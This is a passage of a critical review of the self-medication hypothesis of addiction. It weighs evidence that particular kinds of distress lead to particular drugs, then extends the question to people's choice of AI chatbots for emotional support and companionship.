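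These results support the hypothesis less than they seem to. The opiate prediction was mostly that these patients would have more problems, so a difference in severity could produce much the same result as a difference in kind, as in Milkman's sample. The depressant prediction is more distinctive because it was that these patients would show more restraint, not more problems, but I would be inclined to trust it further if anyone had measured them before they started drinking. The failure of the stimulant prediction is also more damaging than it looks, because heavy stimulant use can itself make people suspicious and leaves them low when it wears off. The drug alone might have produced the predicted profile, yet the prediction still failed.

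### Traits and drugs

Other researchers have started from personality traits rather than Khantzian's pairings. Murphy, Taylor and Elliott (2012) reviewed several of these studies in *The detrimental effects of emotional process dysregulation on decision-making in substance dependence*. People high in one important trait, anxiety sensitivity, fear the bodily signs of anxiety, such as dizziness, because they expect them to lead to something terrible. In one study, they were more likely to use mainly heroin than mainly cocaine. In another, they were less likely than people with moderate scores to name cocaine as their drug of choice.

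This finding is plausible because cocaine can cause anxiety and opiates can reduce it. It may reflect what people avoid more than what they seek, since someone who panics when their heart races has good reason to dislike cocaine, whatever they use instead. The finding also differs from Khantzian's claim, because he matched heroin with rage, not with fear of one's own heartbeat.

The rest of the evidence in the review is contradictory. One team linked anxiety sensitivity to dependence on anti-anxiety drugs, hopelessness to opiates, sensation-seeking to alcohol and impulsivity to cocaine, but found no connection between the negative traits and alcohol. Another team found that people high in anxiety sensitivity named alcohol as their drug of choice. In other studies, depressed adolescents used more cocaine a year later, which Murphy and colleagues count against the idea that unhappiness leads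 selectively to opiates and sedatives. Khantzian could count the same result in his favour, because he thought cocaine relieved depression. So there are at least two theories of which feelings lead to which drugs, and the same result can support one while contradicting the other.

### Adolescents in Montreal

Few teenagers have taken drugs long enough for the drugs to have changed their personalities, so studying them avoids one difficulty with studying patients. In *Personality to Prescription Drug Misuse in Adolescents*, Stewart, Chinneck and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,024 Grade 9 students at 31 Montreal high schools, and surveyed 2,869 of them again a year later. They measured personality in the first year, and symptoms and prescription drug misuse in both years. They predicted that hopeless students would become depressed and misuse opioids, and that students high in anxiety sensitivity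 would become anxious and misuse sedatives or tranquillisers.

Their statistical model supported both predictions, but the effects were tiny. The estimated effect of hopelessness on opioid misuse through depression was 0.003, and the lower end of its margin of error was zero when rounded to three decimal places. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that a sample this large can make small effects statistically significant.

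Before statistical adjustment, the correlations from the same survey look much less like the invented table than the conclusion suggests. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Symptoms in Grade 10 | Opioids | Sedatives or tranquillisers | Stimulants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Anxiety | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Attention and hyperactivity problems | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
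| Conduct problems | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Depression correlated more strongly with sedative misuse than with opioid misuse. It also correlated more strongly with sedative misuse than anxiety did. Anxiety sensitivity, measured the year before, had almost no correlation with sedative misuse. The adjusted model may be the better guide because it accounts for factors these correlations ignore, such as earlier drug use and the overlap between depression and anxiety. But a pattern that appears only after so much adjustment would not help predict which drug a particular teenager will take.

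Stewart and colleagues also did not test the paths from depression to sedatives and from anxiety to opioids, which they would have needed to do to show that the symptoms lead to different drugs. They did test whether hopelessness led to anxiety as well as depression, and whether anxiety sensitivity led to depression as well as anxiety. Neither added path improved the model, which suggests that the traits lead to different symptoms.

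The row for conduct problems is the most relevant to Khantzian. Conduct problems are only a rough stand-in for rage, since the questionnaire also covers behavior such as lying and cheating, but they are the closest measure in the survey. The figure is the same for all three classes of drug, though the one for opioids should stand out if angry young people were drawn to them. However, only 88 students had ever misused opioids, and many of them may have done so only once or twice. Khantzian's claim is about the drug that people come back to, and most of these students had not had time to find one.

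### Availability, price and custom

People can only prefer drugs they have come across. According to a short history of heroin in the United States in Milkman's dissertation, opiates were so scarce by the early 1940s that the number of known addicts had fallen to about 20,000. Heroin became easier to get after the war, and by the early 1950s estimates had reached about 60,000. Unbearable rage is unlikely to have tripled in the same few years, so the increase probably had more to do with supply.

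Price and custom influence the choice of drug in a similar way. The tradesman in Khantzian's 1981 chapter drank with his workmates in a pub, which can explain why he took up alcohol rather than heroin without reference to any particular feeling. Many American students who take stimulants without a prescription do so to study or because it is what people do at parties.

Khantzian's usual defence would be that these things determine what people try, while feelings determine what they go back to. Milkman tried to respect this sensible distinction by requiring that the amphetamine users had tried opiates. But most studies record only what people use or what a clinic is treating them for, not what else they have tried. If a man has used only alcohol, we can learn little about him from his "drug of choice".

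Availability alone can produce specificity. Doctors prescribe stimulants for attention problems, so teenagers with these problems are more likely to have stimulants at home and can take more than prescribed. Stewart and colleagues mention this possibility. A researcher would then find a real match between drug and symptom, but it would reflect the doctor's choice of drug rather than the teenager's.

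### The case for giving it up

Anna Lembke, an American psychiatrist, argued in 2012 that it was time to abandon the self-medication hypothesis for people with psychiatric disorders. She took the hypothesis to mean that these people use drugs to relieve their symptoms, that a drug's pharmacology determines who prefers it, and that treating the disorder should therefore improve the addiction. On her reading of the literature, robust evidence was strikingly absent. She also thought the hypothesis had done harm. It began as a compassionate way to see addicted patients, but clinicians who regard addiction as a symptom of something else may fail to diagnose or treat it. Lembke (2013) called for a "paradigm shift" in *From self‐medication to intoxication*.

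Her complaint about clinical practice could be right even if the hypothesis were true, because someone who started drinking out of anxiety can still need treatment for the drinking. She was right about the evidence on matches between diagnoses and drugs. *The shadow side of motives* (Potvin and Khazaal, 2026), an opinion article, lists some cases that go against what the hypothesis predicts. People with bipolar disorder take cocaine while they are manic. People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) take opioids, and people whose personality disorders already make them impulsive take drugs that loosen their inhibitions further.

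These examples weaken the theory that each diagnosis leads people to a particular drug. They weaken Khantzian's own version much less, because it allowed for overactive cocaine users from the start and by 1997 no longer depended on diagnoses. In his version, someone with ADHD might take opioids because they are angry. That may be a fair reply in any given case, but only if someone has measured the anger.

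The psychiatrist Thomas Kosten objects that drugs as different as heroin and cocaine act on a shared dopamine pathway, part of the brain system that makes rewards seem worth pursuing. If that pathway is what makes drugs addictive, heroin's calm and cocaine's energy may be incidental, and there is no need to look for a feeling that matches each drug. This is a persuasive account of why all these drugs can be addictive, but a less persuasive one of why a person prefers one of them. Food also acts on the brain's reward system, and people still prefer some foods to others.

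The Australian researcher Shane Darke offered a compromise after reviewing the hypothesis as it applies to heroin. He reasoned that if self-medication matters anywhere, it should be visible in people who use such a dangerous drug. According to *Pathways to heroin dependence*, a summary by the National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre in Sydney, Darke thought that the severe distress of heroin users, much of it dating from childhood, was consistent with the hypothesis. He found less support for specificity, the idea that people choose a drug for the particular feeling it relieves, because heroin users typically take many other drugs as well, and he concluded that the hypothesis did not need it.

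Darke is right that the claim about relief does not logically depend on the claim about specificity. But specificity was the part of the theory that could explain why the physician took opiates and the accountant took cocaine, and without it the theory makes fewer testable predictions.

### Khantzian's replies

Khantzian replied to Darke in 2013 and still defended specificity. He conceded that he lacked empirical evidence for it and relied on what he had seen in practice. He said that heroin users took many drugs but, when he asked, repeatedly told him they still preferred heroin. He thought they took the others to deal with the further problems that heroin dependence had caused.

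Khantzian also compared heroin with psychiatric medication. During his training in the 1960s, psychiatrists stopped calling drugs "minor" and "major" tranquillisers and began naming them for their effects, as antidepressants or antipsychotics. An antidepressant may also reduce anxiety, but nobody concludes that it has no main effect. Khantzian argued that an opiate similarly has a main effect, countering rage, while also easing other unpleasant feelings. The comparison is good but helps him less than he thought, because a pharmacist cannot tell from a prescription for antidepressants whether the customer is depressed or anxious. If opiates ease most kinds of misery, a person's use of heroin is an equally poor guide to what they feel.

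Darke had also asked how drug use could be an attempt to feel better when it causes so much pain. Khantzian replied that users may come to repeat a suffering they can control in place of one that is vague and beyond their control, and that they are also poor at anticipating danger. This is an interesting idea about addiction, but it widens the theory again, because drug use now supports self-medication whether it relieves pain or causes it.

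His other defence was that people who cannot get the drug they prefer will substitute another or change the dose. A man who wants heroin to calm his rage but cannot get it may drink until alcohol has a similar effect. This is plausible and fits Khantzian's view that heavy drinking has different effects from light drinking. But it also makes specificity very hard to refute. An angry heroin user confirms the theory, an angry heavy drinker can be said to have found a substitute, and an angry cocaine user may be compensating for something else. *The self-medication hypothesis of substance use disorders* had already acknowledged that each class of drug relieves "a range of painful affect states".

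However, if the reply about dose is stated in advance, it makes a more specific prediction than the original hypothesis. Angry drinkers should drink heavily, and emotionally constricted drinkers should prefer to stop after a few drinks. Angry people who can get both opiates and alcohol should prefer opiates, and should return to them when a shortage ends. A large group of angry drinkers who had tried heroin but preferred a few drinks would count against Khantzian's hypothesis. The studies comparing users of different drugs have not tested this, because they group people by drug, not by how much they take.

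### Attention disorders as a test case

ADHD should be a good test of specificity. Doctors treat it with stimulants, so we would expect people with untreated ADHD to discover stimulants for themselves, as Khantzian thought his accountant had. *Self-medication of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder symptoms with psychoactive substances in adults* (Adamou and Petrou, 2026) covers 109 studies, reviews and other publications that discuss this idea. In the large majority, the authors inferred self-medication from the fact that people with ADHD symptoms used a drug, or from users' own explanations, without testing whether the drug changed the symptoms.

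Nicotine is the exception. In small controlled studies, nicotine patches reduced ADHD symptoms and low mood in adults with the disorder, whether or not they smoked. The result for non-smokers matters because in smokers a patch might only relieve withdrawal. These experiments show that nicotine can help with the symptoms, but not that people with ADHD smoke for that reason or would choose cigarettes over other drugs.

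The evidence is weaker for the drugs that people usually have in mind. Seven of the nine publications on cocaine presented its use as self-medication, but several were case reports and clinical descriptions from the 1980s and 1990s, the same kind of evidence as Khantzian's. In one study of people who used amphetamine-type drugs, those with ADHD were no more likely than the others to report using them to cope. Caffeine is perhaps the most informative case, because it is legal, cheap and sold everywhere, so people who need a stimulant should have little trouble getting it. The one study that directly tested whether caffeine consumption rises with ADHD symptoms found no association, though caffeine may just be too weak to help.

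Adamou and Petrou searched only for publications that used the language of self-medication or motives, so their collection over-represents people who take the idea seriously. They cannot say whether self-medication explains drug use better than impulsiveness or an inherited tendency to both ADHD and addiction. A single reviewer, working with a language model, sorted the publications, largely from titles and abstracts. The main finding, that few authors had tested the self-medication hypothesis, is more striking because the search favored those interested in it.

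### Using drugs to feel nothing

All of these tests assume that people want relief from a particular feeling. Potvin and Khazaal think this is much truer of someone who has a drink to relieve stress than of someone who takes large quantities of a drug to blot out thoughts and memories. They call this blotting out dissociation, meaning detachment from one's own experience, and point out that the usual questionnaires about motives for drug use have omitted it. They also distinguish it from self-destruction, in which people use drugs to attack themselves, whereas someone who wants to be numb may be trying to get through the night.

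If Potvin and Khazaal are right, the link between the choice of drug and the feeling it relieves should weaken as addiction gets worse. Alcohol in high doses, opioids, cannabis and ketamine can all produce detachment, so a person who wants to feel nothing has little reason to prefer one. That would help explain why researchers who recruit from hospitals and clinics keep finding people who take several drugs for much the same reasons. Khantzian might have been describing a real preference that people have early on and later lose. This is a proposal with little direct evidence so far, and it is hard to reconcile with the patients who told Khantzian, after years of addiction, that heroin was still their favourite.

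Dissociation also fits parts of Khantzian's own account, since he knew that very heavy drinking obliterates feeling. But he does disagree with Potvin and Khazaal about self-destruction. He hardly ever saw it as a reason for starting to use drugs, whereas they think shame or hopelessness can turn drug use into a way of harming oneself. They accept that people can behave self-destructively without a self-destructive motive, so the disagreement is difficult to settle by observing behaviour.

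### How much of specificity survives

The claim that different kinds of distress lead to different drugs has weak to moderate support. The most believable part is that people who are frightened by the sensations of anxiety tend to avoid cocaine. Some evidence suggests that opiate users are more hostile than other users, although they may simply be more troubled in general, and that people who depend on depressants tightly control their emotions. Khantzian's account of stimulants has held up poorly. Nothing in these studies suggests that a real nurse could guess right anywhere near seven times in ten.

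The claim that people choose a drug because it relieves their particular feeling is less well supported, because hardly anyone has tested it. A test would require measuring the feeling before and after the drug, in people who had tried other drugs and could get them. Clinicians still believe the claim. In *Why Someone's "Drug of Choice" Matters*, Gold (2025) maintains that people have reasons for preferring particular drugs, and that a preferred drug can make a person feel temporarily normal. That is probably true of some people, and Khantzian's accountant may have been one of them, but as a general rule about addiction the claim is more likely false than true.

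## Does the choice of a chatbot follow the feeling it relieves?

Someone in distress can phone a friend, drink alcohol, play a game or open a chatbot. The chatbot may be a general-purpose assistant or a companion, and people can use either for advice, reassurance, company or role-play. Each of these choices could depend on which feeling the person wants to relieve. Lonely people might prefer chatbots to alcohol, or companion chatbots to assistants, or they might use the same assistant as everyone else but use it for company.

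As with drugs, showing that unhappy people use chatbots more does not show that they choose them to relieve a particular feeling. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* lists loneliness, social anxiety, depressive symptoms, low self-esteem and rumination (going over the same troubling thoughts) among the correlates of problematic use. But because the list covers only one tool, it cannot show whether lonely people and depressed people would choose different things.

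### A chatbot or something else

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries about using AI for emotional support. Socioeconomic status predicted such use better than any other factor examined, and better-off people were more likely to use AI this way. Users also tended to be aged 25 to 44, married and religious. According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), most respondents who used AI for emotional support did so to cope with stress and anxiety, and relationship problems were also a common reason.

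Better-off people are not usually the most distressed, so their greater use of chatbots probably has more to do with access and habit, perhaps because they already use them at work. Stress and anxiety explain why someone wants relief, but many people would also give them as reasons for having a drink or playing a game, so they don't explain why someone looks for that relief in a chatbot.

People may turn to both chatbots and other people for support rather than choosing between them. Drexel University (2026) describes a study of millions of Reddit posts in which most users regarded chatbots as a supplement to human therapy, not a substitute for it.

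Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience, good or bad, and say whether they would rather share it with an AI chatbot or another participant. In all three studies with this design, 63 to 76 percent chose the chatbot. In a separate study by the same team, 25 percent of people said at the outset that they would choose AI to discuss personal issues, while 82 percent said they would choose a human (they could name both). The researchers suggest that "human" meant a stranger in the first case and could include a friend or a therapist in the second. If they are right, the appeal of a chatbot depends heavily on who else is available.

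Participants who chose the chatbot thought a human would be far more judgmental and only slightly more supportive. Those who chose the human thought the two were about equally non-judgmental but expected much more support from the human. This is roughly what we would expect from specificity if the first group feared judgment and the second wanted warmth. But the analysis explains people's choices by what they believed about the listeners, not by what they were feeling, and a person can think strangers are judgmental without being particularly afraid of them.

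### Getting the listener one chose

In two of these studies, the researchers then randomly assigned each person a human or AI partner, whatever they had chosen, and told them which it was. The pairs exchanged text messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The AI and the human listeners had the same instructions, to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis covered 944 people, divided as follows.

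| | Talked to AI | Talked to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Chose AI | 358 | 258 |
| Chose a human | 171 | 157 |

People who chose the AI and got it rated their conversations higher on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and wanting to continue than people who talked to a human did. People who wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but their other ratings were not significantly higher. The AI's replies do not seem to explain this, because a language model scored them as equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen the AI.

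The same kind of reply seems to help some people more than others, and the people it helps most have tended to choose it. This pattern resembles the one Khantzian described. However, the researchers randomised the partner but not the preference, so the people who chose AI may simply have liked AI. If everyone knew which listener suited them, those who chose a human should also have benefited from getting one. But they rated human partners no higher than people who had wanted the AI did, and they reported less emotional support than they had expected. They may have wanted something different from five minutes with a stranger.

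The conversation also changed which partner people wanted next. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70 percent said they would choose an AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared whether or not people had originally wanted the AI. This makes it harder to infer people's needs from their preferences, because the researchers had produced part of the preference by assigning the partner.

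The study in which 25 percent of people initially chose AI for personal issues lasted 28 days and was run with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers analysed 981 people whom they had asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. By the end, the share who would choose AI had risen to 32 percent, and the share who would choose a human had fallen from 82 to 77 percent. The share choosing AI rose from 32 to 43 percent among people told to discuss personal topics and hardly changed among those given impersonal ones.

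Familiarity alone would not produce that difference, since both groups talked to the chatbot every day. People seem to come to prefer a chatbot for personal matters after using it for them, which fits Khantzian's account of someone finding relief by chance and returning to it. But specificity also requires different people to come to prefer different things, and here preferences moved towards AI. Shi and colleagues also measured stated preferences and did not track whom people actually turned to.

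### A warm chatbot or a plain one

The best evidence on choosing between chatbots comes from *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), a study of 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents. Each adolescent read two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. One chatbot was warm and spoke as a friend might, telling the student "I've got your back no matter what happens." The other was kind but informational, and mentioned that AI does not have feelings. Both encouraged the student to talk to the group. The adolescents then said which chatbot they would rather use.

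Of the 253 adolescents who expressed a view, 67 percent preferred the warm chatbot, 14 percent preferred the plain one, and 19 percent liked both equally. The researchers also measured six kinds of difficulty, so this is unusually close to a proper test of specificity. Those who preferred the warm chatbot had worse family relationships, more stress and more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. They also had worse relationships with other young people than those who liked both. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups. Social isolation differed only slightly across the groups, and not reliably between any two of them.

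The findings do not establish that anxiety attracts young people to warm chatbots while depression does not. The adolescents rated their own anxiety and stress, but their parents rated the adolescents' depression, which parents can easily miss. The result was significant for anxiety and not for depression, but the researchers did not directly test whether the two effects differ.

The U.S. average on the anxiety questionnaire is 50. Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot averaged 51, so they were about as anxious as other American children. The roughly 35 who preferred the plain one were unusually calm, averaging 45. The finding may therefore be mainly due to this small group of calm adolescents, who didn't need comfort, rather than to anxious adolescents seeking it.

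Where the groups differed, more difficulty went with a preference for the warm chatbot. No kind of difficulty went with a preference for the plain one. Specificity would require such a link if the plain chatbot relieved something the warm one did not, but it may not relieve anything in particular. A fairer test would compare a companion with, say, a chatbot that gives structured exercises for worry, and would have people use the chatbots instead of reading about them.

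### Company, stories and advice

People can use the same chatbot in many ways. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people moved among venting, reflection, company and practical problem-solving as part of everyday coping. A heroin user who wants a stimulant has to find another drug, but a chatbot user who wants something different can ask the same chatbot for it. Two people with different troubles may therefore choose the same chatbot and get different things from it.

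Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, studied 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to user-created characters. The study's chat logs contained far more companionship than participants reported. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say that company was their main reason for using the service, but they did not use it more intensively overall. This result is promising for specificity because it links a lack of company to a particular use of the chatbot rather than to heavier use.

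The association was weak, though. Social network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of time on the service together accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in who named company as their main purpose. Single people were slightly less likely than others to name it. In the logs that 237 participants donated, network size had no relationship to the share of conversations that involved companionship. People with few friends may be readier to say that they want company from a chatbot, and people with many friends may get much the same from it but call it entertainment. Of those who said they used the service mainly for entertainment, 80 percent had conversations that included emotional support.

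People who came mainly for company also reported lower well-being than other users. The gap was wider among those who used the chatbots more intensively or confided in them more, although heavier use in general went with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues suggest that relying on chatbots for company might keep people from turning to others, or that people who are already unhappy might seek company from chatbots and use them more. What people use a chatbot for seems to matter more than how much they use it. However, part of the gap comes from the measure of well-being, which included loneliness and social support. People who want company from a chatbot are likely to score badly on those even if the rest of their lives is going well.

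Loneliness does not reliably distinguish heavy users from other users either. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) sorted users of companion chatbots into seven groups by their habits and psychological traits. One group, 18 percent of the sample, used chatbots heavily but was less lonely than average. Another group, 15 percent of the sample, was very lonely but used them no more than average. The chatbot might have made the first group less lonely, and a single survey cannot rule that out. The second group is harder to reconcile with the idea that loneliness strongly draws people to companion chatbots.

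### Types of heavy user

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, sorted people by what they used a chatbot for. They read 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own use as addictive and found three types:

- 125 were absorbed in role-play, often preferring its fictional world to their own lives.
- 86 had formed a strong attachment to a chatbot as a friend, partner or relative.
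- 13 were caught in what the researchers call an "epistemic rabbit hole", an endless pursuit of questions and ideas.

The researchers could not assign a type to the rest.

The types seem to attract people with different troubles. Among the role-players, 22 described maladaptive daydreaming, fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. One of them said a chatbot based on a public figure they already fantasised about had made the habit far more intense. Someone in the companion group had low self-esteem and became hooked on constant compliments. Among entries that mentioned symptoms, 21 of 58 in the companion group described difficulty managing emotions, compared with 14 of 83 among the role-players.

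This is the closest chatbot research has come to Khantzian's case histories, and it shares their weaknesses. The researchers identified both the type of user and the person's trouble from the same post, so they could count someone as both a role-player and a person seeking escape because of one remark about escaping into stories. They also had to assign a single type to people who fitted two, most often role-play and companionship. The difficulty with emotions may have been a result of the attachment, and the researchers classified it that way.

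One person used role-play to recreate feelings from a traumatic experience and cope with them, rather than to escape. Another, in the companion group, fell in love with a character called "Clingy GF" after the service recommended it. They said the character made them feel that the focus was on them for once, unlike their former partner. The chatbot may have matched the person's feeling, but they did not search for it. As with drugs, people's preferences depend partly on what they are offered.

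In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) examined teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots. They took 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts and grouped them into 53 topics. Users described chatbots as sources of comfort and recognition, a way to explore identity, and practice for relationships. They also described attachment they found hard to control, chatbots replacing friends, and disruption to school. Some users felt guilt or grief over a chatbot they knew was artificial.

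In these accounts, companions served many purposes, so we can tell little about which need a companion meets just from knowing that a teenager relies on it. Some users also described chatbots drifting into unwanted romantic or sexual roles. People therefore don't always choose the kind of conversation they have with a chatbot, and researchers who infer a person's needs from chat logs could get them wrong. Namvarpour and colleagues had a language model judge from the text whether a teenager had written each post, and did not verify anyone's age. They also searched for posts that mentioned attachment, distress and overuse, so the collection cannot show how common these problems are.

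### Motives and later trouble

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a single point in time, but *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 American adults for a year. All had taken part in a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024. Some used AI as they normally would, and others talked to a chatbot daily about social and emotional matters. At the end of the experiment, they rated four motives for using AI: escaping stress and problems, relieving loneliness or having something to interact with, being entertained, and learning or getting things done. In August 2025, they answered ten questions about problematic use, such as whether they lost sleep over AI or hid how much they used it.

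All four motives predicted problematic use a year later. The first column of figures below gives the difference in problematic use, on a scale from 1 to 5, associated with a motive one standard deviation stronger (roughly the typical distance between a person and the average). The other columns give the share of that association accounted for by using AI to manage feelings and difficulties, and the share accounted for by how often people used it. The researchers estimated these shares in separate models, so they can add up to more than 100 percent.

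| Motive in 2024 | Difference in problematic use in 2025 | Share through emotional use | Share through frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.33 | 77% | 22% |
| Escape | 0.31 | 52% | 17% |
| Entertainment | 0.29 | 57% | 19% |
| Instrumental (learning and tasks) | 0.20 | 94% | 39% |

The social motive has the largest figure, but the differences between motives could easily have arisen by chance. When Suh and colleagues put all four motives into one model, none predicted problematic use independently of the others, and no two differed reliably. One reason is that the motives overlapped, since people who wanted escape also tended to want company. The motives are also hard to rank fairly because about half the sample had no escape motive, while more than a third gave the instrumental motive the highest possible rating. With only 114 people, a real difference between motives could have gone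 unnoticed.

The shares are also less certain than they look. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use only in 2025, in the same survey as problematic use, so they can't show that one led to the other. People who had lost control of their use might have begun to see it as emotional. The survey measured emotional use with two statements, that people used AI "to manage my feelings" and "to overcome certain difficulties", and the second could include practical problems such as a broken spreadsheet. One of the questions about problematic use also asked about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to emotional use. The researchers checked for this overlap by removing that question and by using each statement alone, and emotional use still accounted for part of the association each time.

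Problems were mild throughout. The average score was 1.62, only seven people scored above the midpoint of 3, and nobody averaged 4 or more. People who dropped out were younger, more impulsive, and more likely to have reported a mental health condition, so those who remained were probably at lower risk. The results describe small differences among people who mostly had their use under control.

The results fit Khantzian's claim about relief fairly well, because turning to AI to manage feelings was more closely tied to trouble than using it often. They don't support his claim about specificity, but the study could hardly have supported it, because it measured trouble with AI in general. Even if loneliness had predicted far more trouble than boredom did, that would not show that lonely and bored people choose different chatbots. The researchers asked how often people used each of 13 services,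 from Microsoft Copilot to Replika, but analyzed only each person's highest figure. Comparing motives across services would be a natural next step, though it would need a much larger sample.

### Social anxiety and trouble naming feelings

Social anxiety is a good candidate for a feeling that leads people to choose a chatbot in particular, because a chatbot lets them talk without facing a possible critic, whereas a drink can only make the critic less frightening. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students*, surveyed 400 undergraduates and proposed a chain from loneliness to social anxiety, then to weaker self-control, and finally to problematic use. They measured all four at the same time, so the order is an assumption.

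The effect of social anxiety is also hard to separate from that of loneliness. *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* cites earlier research that found a correlation above 0.7 between the two. Depression raises the same difficulty. *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship* treats loneliness as a link between depression and using chatbots for company. If that is right, a study that measured only depression would attribute to it a preference for chatbots that was due to loneliness.

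Khantzian also emphasized trouble naming feelings, which psychologists call alexithymia. It should affect the choice between a drug and a chatbot, because alcohol works even if the drinker can't tell what is wrong, whereas a chatbot needs a message to reply to. People with alexithymia might therefore prefer alcohol, a game or a role-played story to a conversation about their feelings.

A chatbot might instead help people identify what they feel. If someone describes what happened at work, for example, it may reply that this sounds humiliating, giving them the word they were missing. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, a theoretical article, cites research linking emotionally responsive chatbots to greater clarity about feelings and better labelling of them, especially in people who regulate their emotions poorly. The article also warns that long reliance on this help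 could keep people from learning to do it themselves.

The closest evidence on alexithymia concerns internet use as a whole. In *Alexithymia and Internet Addiction*, Utkarsh and Kanwar (2025) found that alexithymia might lead to internet addiction through weaker social connections and through impulsiveness. Depression did not significantly change this pattern. But internet use includes gambling, pornography, games and conversations with friends, so the study cannot show whether people who struggle to name their feelings prefer chatbots or avoid them.

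### The missing comparison

The available studies compare several feelings in relation to one tool, several uses of one tool, or people's preferences between two listeners. None measures both several kinds of distress and the use of several available tools in the same people. So far, the evidence supports at most the conclusion that distressed people tend to want a warm, responsive chatbot, and that people with few close ties are slightly more likely to say they use one for company. Specificity has weaker support for chatbots than for drugs, mainly because researchers have studied drugs for much longer.

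A proper test would need participants who had already tried a companion chatbot, a general-purpose assistant, games and alcohol, and who had at least one friend they could call. Researchers would measure participants' usual levels of loneliness, social anxiety, anger, low mood and difficulty naming feelings, and write down in advance which option they expected each participant to favour. Over several weeks, participants would record what they felt whenever they wanted relief, what they turned to, and how they felt half an hour later. They would also record what they used each chatbot for, since one app can serve several purposes.

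Specificity would gain support if people with different feelings preferred different tools. For example, loneliness would have to predict the use of companion chatbots better than it predicted gaming or drinking, while some other feeling predicted gaming or drinking better. The preferred tool would also have to relieve the feeling better than the alternatives did, and the preference would have to last when the alternatives were just as easy to reach. If lonely, angry and anxious people all mostly opened whichever app they used at work, specificity would be wrong about chatbots, even if they all felt better afterwards.

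## Does distress come before use, and does use relieve it?

Khantzian's hypothesis requires that people be in distress before they start using a drug and that the drug relieve that distress. A correlation between drinking and depression doesn't establish either claim, because it could arise in at least three ways.

- Distress leads to use: a woman becomes depressed after a divorce and starts drinking in the evenings.
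- Use leads to distress: a man drinks heavily with his friends, loses his job because of it, and becomes depressed.
- Something else leads to both: a violent childhood leaves someone prone to depression and to heavy drinking, and neither causes the other.

A researcher who surveyed all three people only once would record three depressed drinkers. One person can also have more than one of these histories, since the divorced woman may eventually drink enough to deepen her depression.

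Research on chatbots has the same problem. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) reports that Character.AI users with few offline ties felt lonelier "after" seeking emotional support from chatbots. But a survey taken at a single point in time, like Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, cannot show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

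Following people for years helps, because a depression that begins long after the drinking cannot have started it. But it doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a violent childhood that came before both. Diary studies partly solve this problem by comparing each person with themselves on different days. A person's childhood doesn't change from day to day, so it cannot explain why they drank on Monday but not on Tuesday.

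Experiments give stronger evidence about cause because they assign people to chatbot use at random. For example, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day on either a companion chatbot or word games for three weeks. But experiments mostly test how use affects distress. To test how distress affects use over a long period, researchers would have to make people lonely for years.

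### Following people who later drank heavily

The American psychiatrist George Vaillant followed more than 200 college men and more than 450 working-class boys for about 40 years. The many who developed alcohol problems had not had more depressive or anxiety disorders beforehand than the others. *Alcohol, Anxiety, and Depressive Disorders* (Schuckit, 1996) reviewed this study and others, most of which reached similar conclusions. One followed 80 children who had been severely depressed and found no increased risk of alcoholism 18 years later, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest increase.

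Schuckit, also a psychiatrist, had studied the question in the children of alcoholics, who are about four times as likely as other people to become alcoholics. If they drank to treat depression or an anxiety disorder, the disorder should appear before the drinking problem. His team followed 453 men, some of them sons of alcoholics, for about ten years from the age of 20. The sons of alcoholics were three times as likely as the others to develop an alcohol problem but no more likely to develop major depression or a major anxiety disorder.

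About a third of alcoholics have had a severe depression lasting weeks or more, and many tell their doctors that they drink because of how they feel. Schuckit argued that large amounts of alcohol make people sad while they are drunk and nervous as it wears off. These states usually improve within a few weeks of stopping. A man who drinks every night may wake up anxious and find that a drink calms him, even though the drinking may have caused the anxiety. So Khantzian's patients could have described the relief accurately and still have misled him about whether the distress came before the use.

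The patients clinicians see are also unusual. *Anxiety and Alcohol Use Disorders* reports that 50 to 97 percent of clinic patients with both conditions said they drank to cope with their anxiety. In a national survey, only 21.9 percent of people with anxiety disorders said they used alcohol or drugs this way. Part of the gap arises because the survey included people without a drinking problem. Even so, a psychiatrist who relied on patients, as Khantzian did, would overestimate how often anxious people self-medicate.

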